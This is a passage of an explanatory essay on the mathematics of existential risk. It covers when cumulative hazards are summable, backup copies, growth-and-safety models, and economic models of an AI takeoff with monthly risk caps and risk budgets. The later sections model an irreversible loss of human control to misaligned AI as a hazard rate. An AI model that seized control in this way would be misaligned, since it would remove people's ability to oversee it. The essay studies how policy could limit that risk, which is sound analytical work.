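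Sandberg and Armstrong claim that when $\alpha$ is below one, the number of copies must still grow in proportion to $\log t$. They stretch time so that the risk per unit is constant, then apply their earlier result. That result allows only one round of repairs per unit, and each unit covers more ordinary years as the hazard falls. Their claim is right if repairs become rarer in this way, but if people keep replacing lost copies every year, a fixed number of copies above $1/\alpha$ is enough.

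If each copy's hazard falls only as $1/\ln t$, no fixed number of copies is enough to make the sum of the joint hazard finite. The joint hazard of $N$ copies is $1/(\ln t)^N$, and any power of $\ln t$ eventually grows more slowly than $t$, so the sum is infinite.

### Common-mode risk

All these results assume that copies fail independently. A common-mode risk strikes every copy at once, so adding more copies does not reduce it. If this shared risk has probability $c$ in each period, the total hazard is

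$$h = c + (1-c)\,\mu^N.$$

The table shows what happens when each copy has a 10% annual chance of failing on its own and there is also a 0.1% annual chance of an event that destroys them all.

| Copies | Annual hazard | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.09% | under $10^{-46}$ |
| 2 | 1.10% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 36.4% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 36.8% |

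The first few copies help a lot, but adding more after the fifth gains almost nothing. Eubanks makes the same point with a giant comet. If every year carries a constant chance $\varepsilon$ of an event that kills the whole population, the chance of surviving $n$ years is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, however many copies there are. For permanent survival to be possible, the sum of these common-mode hazards over all years must be finite.

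Partial correlation is less harmful. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which some fraction of the copies always fail together and so count as one copy. Matching the safety of nine independent copies takes 16 copies if half of them fail together, and 80 if 90% do. In both cases, the number of copies still has to grow only logarithmically.

Some common-mode risks come from the backup scheme itself, for example when the system that detects and replaces lost copies makes an error. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent management systems, with further systems to replace those that fail. They expect most of the risk in practice to come from outside the scheme. The last of these outside risks may be physical, since matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

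Identical copies also share their weaknesses. Eubanks describes a game in which acting on odd-numbered turns is safe until turn 999, when it becomes fatal. If every member of a population acts on every odd turn, they all die on turn 999, however many there are. A more varied population survives because some members happen to skip that turn.

For humanity, the obvious way to make independent copies is to settle other planets. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this would protect people mainly against natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Toby Ord estimates natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Eliminating natural risk would cut the total from 16.67% to about 16.66%.

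Most of the remaining risk comes from human activity, including engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that nearby settlements would fail independently of Earth. He asks whether a few Martian colonists would stop a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but he thinks we are many millennia from building them. The chance of surviving that long could be very small. At a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's pessimistic case, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000.

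### Protections that last

If every century faced entirely new dangers and had to start from nothing, lowering the risk would take more and more effort. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives two reasons why steady effort might be enough for a decline like the one in his example, where the risk falls by a tenth each century. Some work protects many centuries at once, such as understanding the risks better, building institutions to manage them, and making civilization more prudent and patient. There may also be only a limited number of new dangers to discover.

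The first reason holds if the protection is permanent. Suppose each century's work cuts the hazard in all later centuries by a tenth. The same amount of work every century then makes the hazard decline geometrically, because each century's cut compounds with the earlier ones.

If protections wear off, steady effort can lower the hazard only so far. Suppose each century's work cuts the hazard by 10%, but the effect lasts only five centuries. No more than five cuts are ever in force at once, so the hazard levels off at $0.9^5$, or 59% of its starting level. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries, but finds it much less plausible that they or their descendants would still do so millions of years from now.

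Ord's argument can still hold if some protection is lost over time, provided that effort keeps growing, even slowly. Suppose a tenth of the accumulated protection disappears each century and people want the hazard to fall as $1/t^{1.5}$. Each cut of a tenth in the hazard lowers its logarithm by 0.105, so by century $t$ they need about $1.5\ln t/0.105$ cuts in force, which is 66 by century 100 and 131 by century 10,000. Replacing a tenth of these takes between six and seven new cuts a century at the earlier date and about 13 at the later one. The effort only has to double each time $t$ is squared, but each cut must remain as easy to make as the last.

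Another reason for hope is that the number of dangerous technologies may be limited, since progress could reach a ceiling after which no new technology creates new risks. If 20 dangerous technologies were still to come, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when first developed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe from all of them would be 35.8%.

However, technologies can remain dangerous after people develop them. If each of those 20 added a permanent annual risk of 0.01%, the total risk would never fall below about 0.2% a year. A ceiling on technology would end the transition risks but not the state risks, which would still have to decline. Thorstad also argues that if today's risk is high because of new technology, we should expect higher risk from the much more powerful technology of the future, unless people learn to manage it.

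Ord compares the remaining risk to a budget that humanity has to spread over its entire future. The comparison fits the mathematics well, because a given chance of permanent survival sets a maximum for the cumulative hazard. If one century uses more than its share, less is left for all later centuries.

### More actors, each of them safer

The number of actors able to cause a catastrophe can grow even as each becomes safer. If the number of actors is multiplied by $g$ each year and each actor's hazard by $r$, their combined hazard in year $t$ is proportional to $(gr)^t$. The total over all years is finite only when $gr$ is below one. Suppose 20 laboratories each carry an independent risk of 0.05% a year, and their number grows by 25% annually. Cutting each laboratory's risk by 20% a year only keeps the combined hazard at 1% a year, because $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. With cuts of 25% a year, $gr$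 is 0.9375, the hazards over all years add up to $0.01/0.0625 = 0.16$, and the chance of permanent survival is about 85%.

At that rate there would be 1.4 million laboratories after 50 years, so the growth would probably slow down. If their number stopped growing, any steady percentage cut in each laboratory's risk would be enough. If their number grew as a power of time, say in proportion to $t$, and the risk from each fell as $1/t^2$, their combined risk would fall as $1/t$, and its sum over time would still be infinite.

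When one dangerous actor's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, 20 independent chances of failure are worse than a single shared flaw with the same probability as each of them. Independence helps with backup copies because only one copy has to survive.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the hazard to fall. In their model, technology grows at a constant rate forever. The level of technology, $A_t$, is also the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a share $x_t$ of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

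$$\lambda(t) = \bar\delta\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a positive constant. Technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts it by three quarters.

If $\beta > \alpha$, society can always reduce the hazard without consuming less. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, the share they consume halves, and the hazard is multiplied by $2 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. If $\beta$ were no greater than $\alpha$, permanent survival would be possible only if consumption fell towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

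How much a planner chooses to consume depends on a number $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar is multiplied by $2^{-\gamma}$, so it falls by half if $\gamma = 1$ and by about 65% if $\gamma = 1.5$.

At first, consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall, in an inverted U. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution, which may grow early in development and decline once people can afford to clean it up.

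Once the planner is buying safety, the benefit of consuming slightly more must equal the harm. A 1% increase in consumption $C$ adds well-being in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$. It also raises the hazard by $\beta$ percent, which puts at risk the expected value of the future, $v$. Setting the two equal gives

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\lambda\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta\,v}.$$

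Consumption keeps growing exponentially in the model, so the long-run hazard depends on how $C^{1-\gamma}$ compares with $v$.

| Value of $\gamma$ | Value of the future, $v$ | Hazard in the long run | Permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows as fast as $C^{1-\gamma}$ | Approaches a positive level | Impossible |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to $t$ | Falls as $1/t$ | Impossible |
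| Above 1 | Levels off | Falls geometrically | Possible |

Permanent survival therefore has a positive probability exactly when $\gamma$ is greater than one. When $\gamma = 1$, society spends ever more on safety and the hazard goes to zero, but the decline is harmonic, so catastrophe is still certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that $\gamma$ is above one and use 1.5 as a central estimate.

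The planner need not care much about the distant future. A planner who discounts it heavily will start buying safety later and accept more total risk, but the condition on $\gamma$ stays the same.

In their worked example, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 more years, to about 0.165%, and in the long run it falls by 0.4% a year. The chance of permanent survival is about 65%. In a rough calculation, the rising phase adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and the falling phase adds about $0.165/0.4$, or 0.41, so the chance of survival is $e^{-0.44}$, or about 64%.

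### Stagnation and faster growth

If technology and policy both stopped changing, the hazard would stay at its current level forever, and permanent survival would be impossible unless that level were zero. With the hazard frozen at today's 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 693 years would be 50%, which is lower than the chance of surviving forever in the example with growth.

Going back to a safer level of technology would not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would again face the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the following century. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeated centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

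Slow growth can also be fatal. If technology grew as a power of time, $t^k$, the hazard in their model would fall as a power law, with

$$\lambda(t) \propto t^{-k(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)/(\beta+\gamma-1)}.$$

With the example's values, the exponent is $-k/5$, so permanent survival is possible only if $k$ is greater than five. A society whose technology improved as $t^4$ would get richer forever and spend more and more on safety, but its spending would not grow quickly enough to make permanent survival possible.

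If the hazard depends on the level of technology, faster growth also helps by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. In the worked example, a sudden ten-year leap forward today lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of permanent survival by 0.7 percentage points, even though the hazard immediately jumps by 22%.

The benefit disappears if safety does not keep up, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example with a hazard of $(1+t)^{k-2}$, where technology grows as $(1+t)^k$ and safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the hazard from $(1+t)^{-1.5}$ to $(1+t)^{-0.5}$. By time $T$ the cumulative hazard has grown to

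$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+T}}\right) \quad\text{in the slower case and}\quad 2\left(\sqrt{1+T}-1\right) \quad\text{in the faster one.}$$

The slower-growing total never exceeds 2, so the chance of permanent survival is 13.5%. The faster-growing total reaches 18 by $T=100$ and increases without limit, so the chance is zero.

Safety measures may improve along with technology. If they multiply the hazard by $A^{-3}$ and technology again grows as $(1+t)^k$, the hazard is $A \times A^{-3}$, or $(1+t)^{-2k}$. Faster growth now raises the chance of permanent survival, from zero when $k$ is 0.5 to 36.8% when it is 1 and 71.7% when it is 2. Whether growth makes people safer therefore depends on how strongly safety measures respond to it.

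Whether faster growth helps also depends on where the risk comes from. If developing a technology is dangerous but having it is not, stagnation is the safest path, because people never run the more advanced experiments. In one version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each doubling of technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens. An endless series of doublings then makes catastrophe certain unless people spend enough on safety, and faster growth only makes the danger come sooner. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth can raise the total risk.

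In the abstract of their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", which leaves room for growth that is too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the December 2025 version, therefore goes too far when it concludes that slowing down is a mistake whenever some danger already exists. The argument in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier text also applies only to speeding up technology as a whole. Slowing the tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines could reduce risk more than any general change of speed. Nor is the model a case against regulation, since growth reduces risk in it largely by making regulation strict sooner.

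### Asserting a safer future

Many people who think existential risk is high today believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, and will soon be much safer if it survives. Thorstad objects that they have given little reason to expect this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about what this wisdom would be and how it would reduce the risk so much.

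He tests the idea on international unity. A government that protects only its own citizens ignores most of the harm a global catastrophe would do. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments take into account by 20 at most. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, a single cut would only lower the risk's floor. For example, a constant risk of 1% a year would become a constant 0.05%, and the annual risks would still add up to infinity.

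The time of perils hypothesis is weaker than summability. In Thorstad's model, the risk drops to a low level and stays there, which makes a long future likely but permanent survival impossible. The perilous period also has to be short. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving it is 64% if it lasts two centuries, 10.7% if it lasts ten and 1.2% if it lasts twenty.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the hypothesis has mostly lacked a strong defence, and they offer their model as one. Thorstad counts the argument among the best available, but he had criticized an earlier version by Aschenbrenner. The danger in that version came from consumption, whereas people worried about AI and engineered pandemics see technology as the main source of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the later model is robust to his criticism. In it, better technology raises the hazard whenever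 society keeps consuming the same share of what it could consume.

Thorstad's second criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that society can always make itself safer by moving workers and research into safety, because safety technologies can be dangerous too. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it, and Ord has warned against developing one for that reason. The later model rules this problem out with the condition $\beta>\alpha$, under which giving up consumption will always reduce the hazard by more than technology raises it. This is close to what Thorstad wants someone to show.

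He also points out that real governments do not behave like an ideal planner. Safety from a global catastrophe benefits every country, so each would prefer that others pay for it. Short election cycles also encourage politicians to neglect the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

The effect of this neglect depends on whether it is constant. In the worked example, if governments always count only a twentieth of the value of preventing a catastrophe, and the value of the future otherwise stays the same, they start spending on safety about a century later. The hazard peaks at about 1.2% a year instead of 0.165%, then falls at roughly the same rate as it would without the neglect. The cumulative hazard is still finite, at about 3.6, but the chance of permanent survival drops from 65% to about 3%.

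The sum could be infinite if neglect persists in another form. The model's planner consumes a shrinking share of potential consumption, with the share falling by about 1.2% a year in the long run. After a century, society would be giving up roughly 70% of what it could consume, and after two centuries about 90%, though people would still get richer by 0.8% a year. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that reduces existential risk while serving other aims.

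If voters, or fear of falling behind a rival country, kept the sacrifice below some fixed share, $x$ would stop falling. The hazard would then rise again with technology, by 2% a year in the worked example, and catastrophe would be certain.

The model also requires growth to continue forever. Thorstad, discussing a different question, notes that income per person growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000 would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries, and that no economist expects such growth to last indefinitely. Suppose growth in the worked example ended after the hazard had been falling for 1,000 years. By then, consumption would have grown roughly 3,000-fold and the hazard would be about 0.003% a year. If the hazard stayed there, humanity would have no chance of lasting forever, though it would have an even chance of lasting about another 23,000 years.

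## How much does the infinite horizon matter over decades or millennia?

The chance of surviving the next thousand years depends only on the hazards in those years, not on the distant future, which alone determines whether the hazards have a finite sum. If the risk is 0.01% a year for a millennium, the chance of surviving that millennium is 90.5%. This is true whether the risk then vanishes, so that the hazards add up to 0.1, or stays at 0.01% forever, so that their sum is infinite. Over a finite horizon, a summable hazard is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good odds.

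### Good odds without a finite sum, and bad odds with one

The harmonic hazard $0.01/t$ has an infinite sum, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the approximation from the section on rates of decline gives

$$S(10^9) \approx e^{-0.00577}\times(10^9)^{-0.01} \approx 0.81,$$

an 81% chance of surviving a billion years. The odds don't fall to even until about $7\times10^{29}$ years have passed, roughly fifty billion billion times the present age of the universe. As noted earlier, this schedule also gives better odds than Ord's geometric one for about 12,600 periods. Ord counts in centuries, so on that scale the doomed schedule stays ahead for more than a million years.

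A hazard that starts at 5% a year and falls by 1% of its current value each year has a finite sum, $0.05/0.01 = 5$, so permanent survival is possible. Its probability is only 0.6%, however, and most of the catastrophes happen early. Only 61% of worlds survive the first decade, and 13% survive the first fifty years.

| Annual hazard | Survival after 100 years | After 10,000 years | After a billion years | Forever |
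|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01/t$ | 94.9% | 90.7% | 80.8% | 0 |
| Constant, one in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 36.8% | 0 |
| 5%, falling by 1% of itself each year | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year, which also makes eventual catastrophe certain, gives better odds of survival than the summable schedule for about the first 5,000 years.

The chance of surviving to a given date depends on the cumulative hazard up to that date, whatever happens later. For a 90% chance, the cumulative hazard can be no more than 0.105. If the hazard is constant, that allows 0.105% a year for a century, 0.0105% a year for a millennium, and about one in 9.5 million a year for a million years. A floor of $f$ adds $fT$ to the cumulative hazard over $T$ years, so it has little effect on the chance of survival until $T$ is a sizeable fraction of $1/f$.

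A low enough floor on the annual risk may never matter. Suppose some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, will end civilization in a trillion years, and the risk of catastrophe until then is a constant 1 in 100 trillion a year. The hazards add up to $10^{12}\times10^{-14}$, or 0.01, so the total risk over that period is about 1%. Without the physical limit, the same hazard would eventually make catastrophe certain, but the probability would take about 69 trillion years to reach 50%.

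### Natural risks and physical limits

Civilization may well end eventually for reasons unrelated to its own technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural disasters and the typical lifespans of mammal species. If the risk were exactly one in 870,000 every year, humanity would have a 98.9% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, a 32% chance of lasting a million, and no chance of lasting forever, however safe its technology became.

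For this reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "survival" to mean avoiding a catastrophe of humanity's own making. A civilization that survives in this sense still eventually dies in a natural disaster. The figure is an upper limit, and people might reduce natural risk by, for example, deflecting asteroids. Even so, whether civilization lasts forever is the wrong test for an AI policy, because a natural disaster could end civilization even if the policy worked.

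A second way for civilization to end also changes what an infinite sum implies. Suppose AI carries a constant risk $a$ each year and nature an independent constant risk $n$. Both are small, so in any year that civilization reaches, the chances that AI or nature ends it are in the ratio $a$ to $n$. The ratio is the same every year, so the chance that AI is what ends civilization is

$$\frac{a}{a+n}.$$

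With an AI hazard $a$ of one in a million and a natural hazard $n$ of one in 870,000, the chance that AI ever causes the catastrophe is 46.5%. If the AI hazard is instead $0.01/t$, the chance is about 13%. The AI hazards have an infinite sum in both cases, but that would make an AI catastrophe certain only if nothing else could end civilization first.

The theorem remains useful because it identifies the schedules for which a forecast doesn't need an end date. On Ord's schedule, the chance of survival is 90.46% over both a thousand centuries and a billion centuries. With a constant risk of 0.01% a year, the chance is 99.0% over a century, 90.5% over a millennium and 36.8% over ten millennia, so a forecast is of little use unless it includes its horizon.

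### Models of an AI takeoff

Recent economic models of AI risk use a much shorter horizon. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate per month is

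$$\lambda(t) = \bigl[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\bigr]\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, is on a logarithmic scale where each additional 0.69 halves the hazard.

The first term in the brackets, $h(F)$, is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model of a given capability. Each month in use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability developers add, so spreading the same gains over more months lowers the monthly step hazard but not the total.

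Slowing a takeoff therefore does not make it safer by itself. Suppose state and step hazard each contribute 0.2 to the cumulative hazard of a full-speed takeoff, which gives a 67.0% chance of survival. At half the speed, the state hazard lasts twice as long and contributes 0.4, while the step hazard still contributes 0.2, so the chance of survival falls to 54.9%. If researchers use the extra time to learn enough to halve both hazards throughout, the total drops to 0.3 and the chance rises to 74.1%.

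Gan's starting point is a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff. The figure comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development that the research group published in August 2026. To convert it into a cumulative hazard $H$, set $1-e^{-H}=0.75$. Then $e^{-H}=\tfrac14$, so

$$H = \ln 4 \approx 1.386.$$

In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month when the takeoff begins to 1.20 a month when it finishes. A rate can exceed one because it isn't a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be $1-e^{-1.2}$, or about 70%.

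The AI Futures Project offers the 75% as a judgment "for the sake of example", and many people would put it lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Those probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.29 for the forecasters and 0.05 to 0.11 for the surveys.

### How the 75% becomes 8%

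The policy that Gan examines most closely reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the same development work that would have taken half of the developer's computing power now takes an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

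By then the developer has accumulated 4.74 units of safety knowledge, which divides the hazard by $e^{4.74}$, or about 114. The final model's hazard rate is therefore 0.049 a month instead of 5.6. The cumulative hazard over the 30 months is about 0.08, compared with 1.386 at full speed.

This result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. Gan infers a value from another guess in the AI Futures Project's example, that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The 8% risk assumes that the true productivity is 0.69 times that value. At the full value, the risk would be 2%. Below 0.57 times the value, keeping the hazard under Gan's monthly ceiling would delay development by more than a year, the time a foreign rival would supposedly need to catch up.

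Knowledge gained from early, weak models must also keep protecting people from later, stronger ones. If half of it became obsolete during the takeoff, the policy would need 1.07 times the inferred productivity to stay under the ceiling. The policy also gives customers no computing power until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Gan's related papers find smaller and larger reductions under other policies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early, lowers a full-speed risk of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing one another with the same companies under a common rule on research. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, while the rule stretches the takeoff to 69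 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. Reducing the monthly hazard can thus matter far more than shortening exposure, provided that safety research works.

### What happens after the takeoff

All these figures count only the hazard during the takeoff. Gan explicitly assumes that the danger ends at completion, perhaps because an extremely capable AI system that is still under control can help to align its successors. *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two rival countries, likewise ends the hazard for both as soon as either reaches the final level of capability. If there is no hazard after a certain date, the sum must be finite. The 8% is the risk for all time only because the model treats AI as the kind of one-time danger discussed in the section on floors, and without that assumption it is the risk over 30 months.

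Gan also tries versions in which the danger continues. Capability stays at its final level, so the step hazard disappears, but safety research goes on and the state hazard declines exponentially. The remaining cumulative hazard is the state hazard's starting rate divided by its rate of decline, as in the earlier example.

We can apply that formula to the policy with the 8% risk. At completion its state hazard is 0.0246 a month. At 0.69 times the inferred productivity, safety research with its usual 5% of computing power would reduce it at a continuous rate of about 0.06 a month. That adds

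$$\frac{0.0246}{0.0597} \approx 0.41$$

to the cumulative hazard and raises the total risk from 8% to about 39%. If safety research stopped at completion and the hazard stayed where it was, the chance of surviving just ten more years would be 5%. The assumption about what follows the takeoff therefore matters as much as anything the model says about the takeoff itself.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no end date. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. There is a hazard only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that current safety methods can handle. The hazard then persists until safety catches up, even if both firms pause.

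For example, suppose both firms are a year of full-speed development ahead of safety, safety advances at half their maximum speed, and being ahead carries a hazard rate of 5% a year. If they pause, safety catches up in two years, and the cumulative hazard is 0.1. If they then advance no faster than safety, they face no further risk, so they have a 90.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If they keep racing, the gap widens and the hazard never drops below 5%, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

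Whether the sum is finite now depends on what the firms choose. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low enough, racing forever is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Because each firm discounts future profits, it behaves as if the horizon were short, and a small annual chance of losing all those profits does not outweigh the gains from staying ahead. The favourable outcome also depends on the hazard being exactly zero once safety has caught up. If even a small fixed risk remained each year, the sum would be infinite.

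### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could cap the risk each company creates, with independent assessors estimating how dangerous its operations are. Its example rule is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

The table shows the chance of catastrophe if each company stays exactly at 1% and the companies' risks are independent.

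| Time at the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% |

The Project calls the 1% threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, 1% is nearly 14,000 times that limit, even though a plane crash does not threaten everyone on Earth.

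The authors derived this figure by working backwards from a total. They suppose that there are three leading companies and that regulation could reduce the risk of an AI takeover to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. They conclude that each company would run an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The table shows that this fits a takeoff of 18 months, the length they suppose for one at full speed. But their proposal is meant to slow the takeoff down. If it added a year, three companies at 1% a month would run a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require an average of 0.57% a month each.

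They also expect the legal cap to be higher than the average, since the early months are probably less dangerous than the later ones. In Gan's version, the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Together with a 30-month limit on the takeoff, this guarantees only that the total risk is at most about 77%, slightly higher than the 75% risk of going at full speed.

### A cap on the rate or a budget for the total

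A cap on monthly risk limits total risk only if something also limits the number of months. A project that runs a 10% risk of catastrophe each month for three months has a 72.9% chance of avoiding one. A project that runs a 2% monthly risk for 30 months has only a 54.5% chance, even though its risk in any given month is one-fifth as high.

In Gan's simulations, a developer can keep the hazard within a ceiling throughout and still face a high total risk. One simple rule slows development just enough to keep the hazard at the ceiling and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It lowers the total risk only from 75% at full speed to 64.5%. When Gan halves the productivity of safety research and adjusts the scenario to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, the same rule takes an extra 25 months and raises the total risk to about 82%. The developer spends so long near the ceiling that the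 accumulated hazard exceeds that of a short, more dangerous takeoff.

A limit on the speed of development has a similar gap. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They show that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns about the technology's dangers. But it limits scale over a fixed number of periods, not accumulated risk. In Gan's terms, slower development spreads out the step hazard and lengthens exposure to the state hazard, so whether it reduces total risk depends on what people learn or build in the meantime.

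Ord proposes a strict risk budget for humanity's entire future, which would directly limit the total risk. He thinks getting the risk down to 1% per century would be an excellent start, but if it stayed there, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average.

A budget that keeps the cumulative hazard from ever exceeding $B$ guarantees a survival chance of at least $1-B$ over any horizon. A constant cap of $c$ per period guarantees only $(1-c)^T$ over $T$ periods, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In Ord's example, the hazards of all future centuries add up to 0.1. A single company at the AI Futures Project's cap would use up that amount in ten months, and three companies would do so in less than three and a half months. Gan's policy with the 8% risk uses about four fifths of it in 30 months, even if the danger then ends.

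The budget is also less sensitive to measurement errors. If the assessors always report half the true hazard, a budget of 0.1 allows a true total of 0.2, which still leaves at least an 80% chance of survival. Under the monthly cap, the same error raises one company's true risk to 2% a month, and its ten-year risk from 70% to 91%.

Once the budget runs out, the hazard would have to be exactly zero, and halting development would not achieve that, because existing systems still carry a state hazard. A regulator would have to reserve part of the budget for them in advance. Someone would also have to divide the total among companies, including those that don't exist yet, and estimate risks decades ahead. The AI Futures Project already worries that companies would pressure the assessors, and that assessments of near-term risk would do little to encourage research with a long-term payoff. A budget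 would give companies more reason to do such research, because the research would make their allowance last longer, but only if they expected the government to enforce the limit years later.

A monthly cap is easier to check, and it stops a company from using its whole allowance on one training run before anyone can learn from the early results. Regulators could keep these advantages and still limit the total by lowering the cap on a fixed schedule. If a company's limit started at 1% a month and each month's limit were 95% of the last, its total could never exceed $0.01/0.05$, or 0.2. Gan points out that under a budget, as under a ceiling, no developer can meet the limit before a rival catches up if safety research is too slow.

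## What follows when nobody knows how fast the hazard is falling?

The theorem needs only a small change when the hazard's path is unknown. Permanent survival has a positive probability exactly when there is some probability, however small, that the true path is summable and never reaches 1. Someone who thinks a constant risk is much more likely than one that falls fast enough to be summable should expect a catastrophe but not treat it as certain.

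### Averaging over possible paths

Suppose there are $k$ possible paths with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and let $S_j(T)$ be the chance of surviving to period $T$ on path $j$. The overall chance is the weighted average

$$S(T) = p_1S_1(T) + p_2S_2(T) + \dots + p_kS_k(T).$$

As $T$ grows, each term approaches $p_j$ times the chance of surviving forever on that path. None of these limits is negative, so their sum is positive exactly when at least one of them is.

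The same holds for infinitely many paths. If the summable paths together have positive probability, then for some whole number $n$ there is a positive probability $q$ of being on a path with at least a one-in-$n$ chance of permanent survival, so the overall chance of permanent survival is at least $q/n$. If the path is certain not to be summable, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability of being on a path where $S(T)$ is still above $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The overall chance of surviving to $T$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus that probability. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, this chance also falls to zero.

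It is tempting to average the cumulative hazards first and then calculate survival from the average, but this can give a far lower answer. Let $H$ be the unknown cumulative hazard in continuous time and $m$ its average. The inequality $e^{-x}\ge 1-x$ gives

$$e^{-H} = e^{-m}\,e^{-(H-m)} \;\ge\; e^{-m}\bigl(1-(H-m)\bigr).$$

Now average both sides over the possible paths. The difference $H-m$ averages to zero, so the chance of survival is at least $e^{-m}$.

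Suppose the cumulative hazard over all time is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. The chance of permanent survival is the average of $e^{-0.1}$ (90.5%) and $e^{-10}$ (0.005%), or 45.2%. That is about 70 times the 0.6% given by $e^{-5.05}$, which uses the average hazard. If the larger total were infinite, the average hazard would be infinite too, but the chance of permanent survival would still be 45.2%.

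### Two possible worlds

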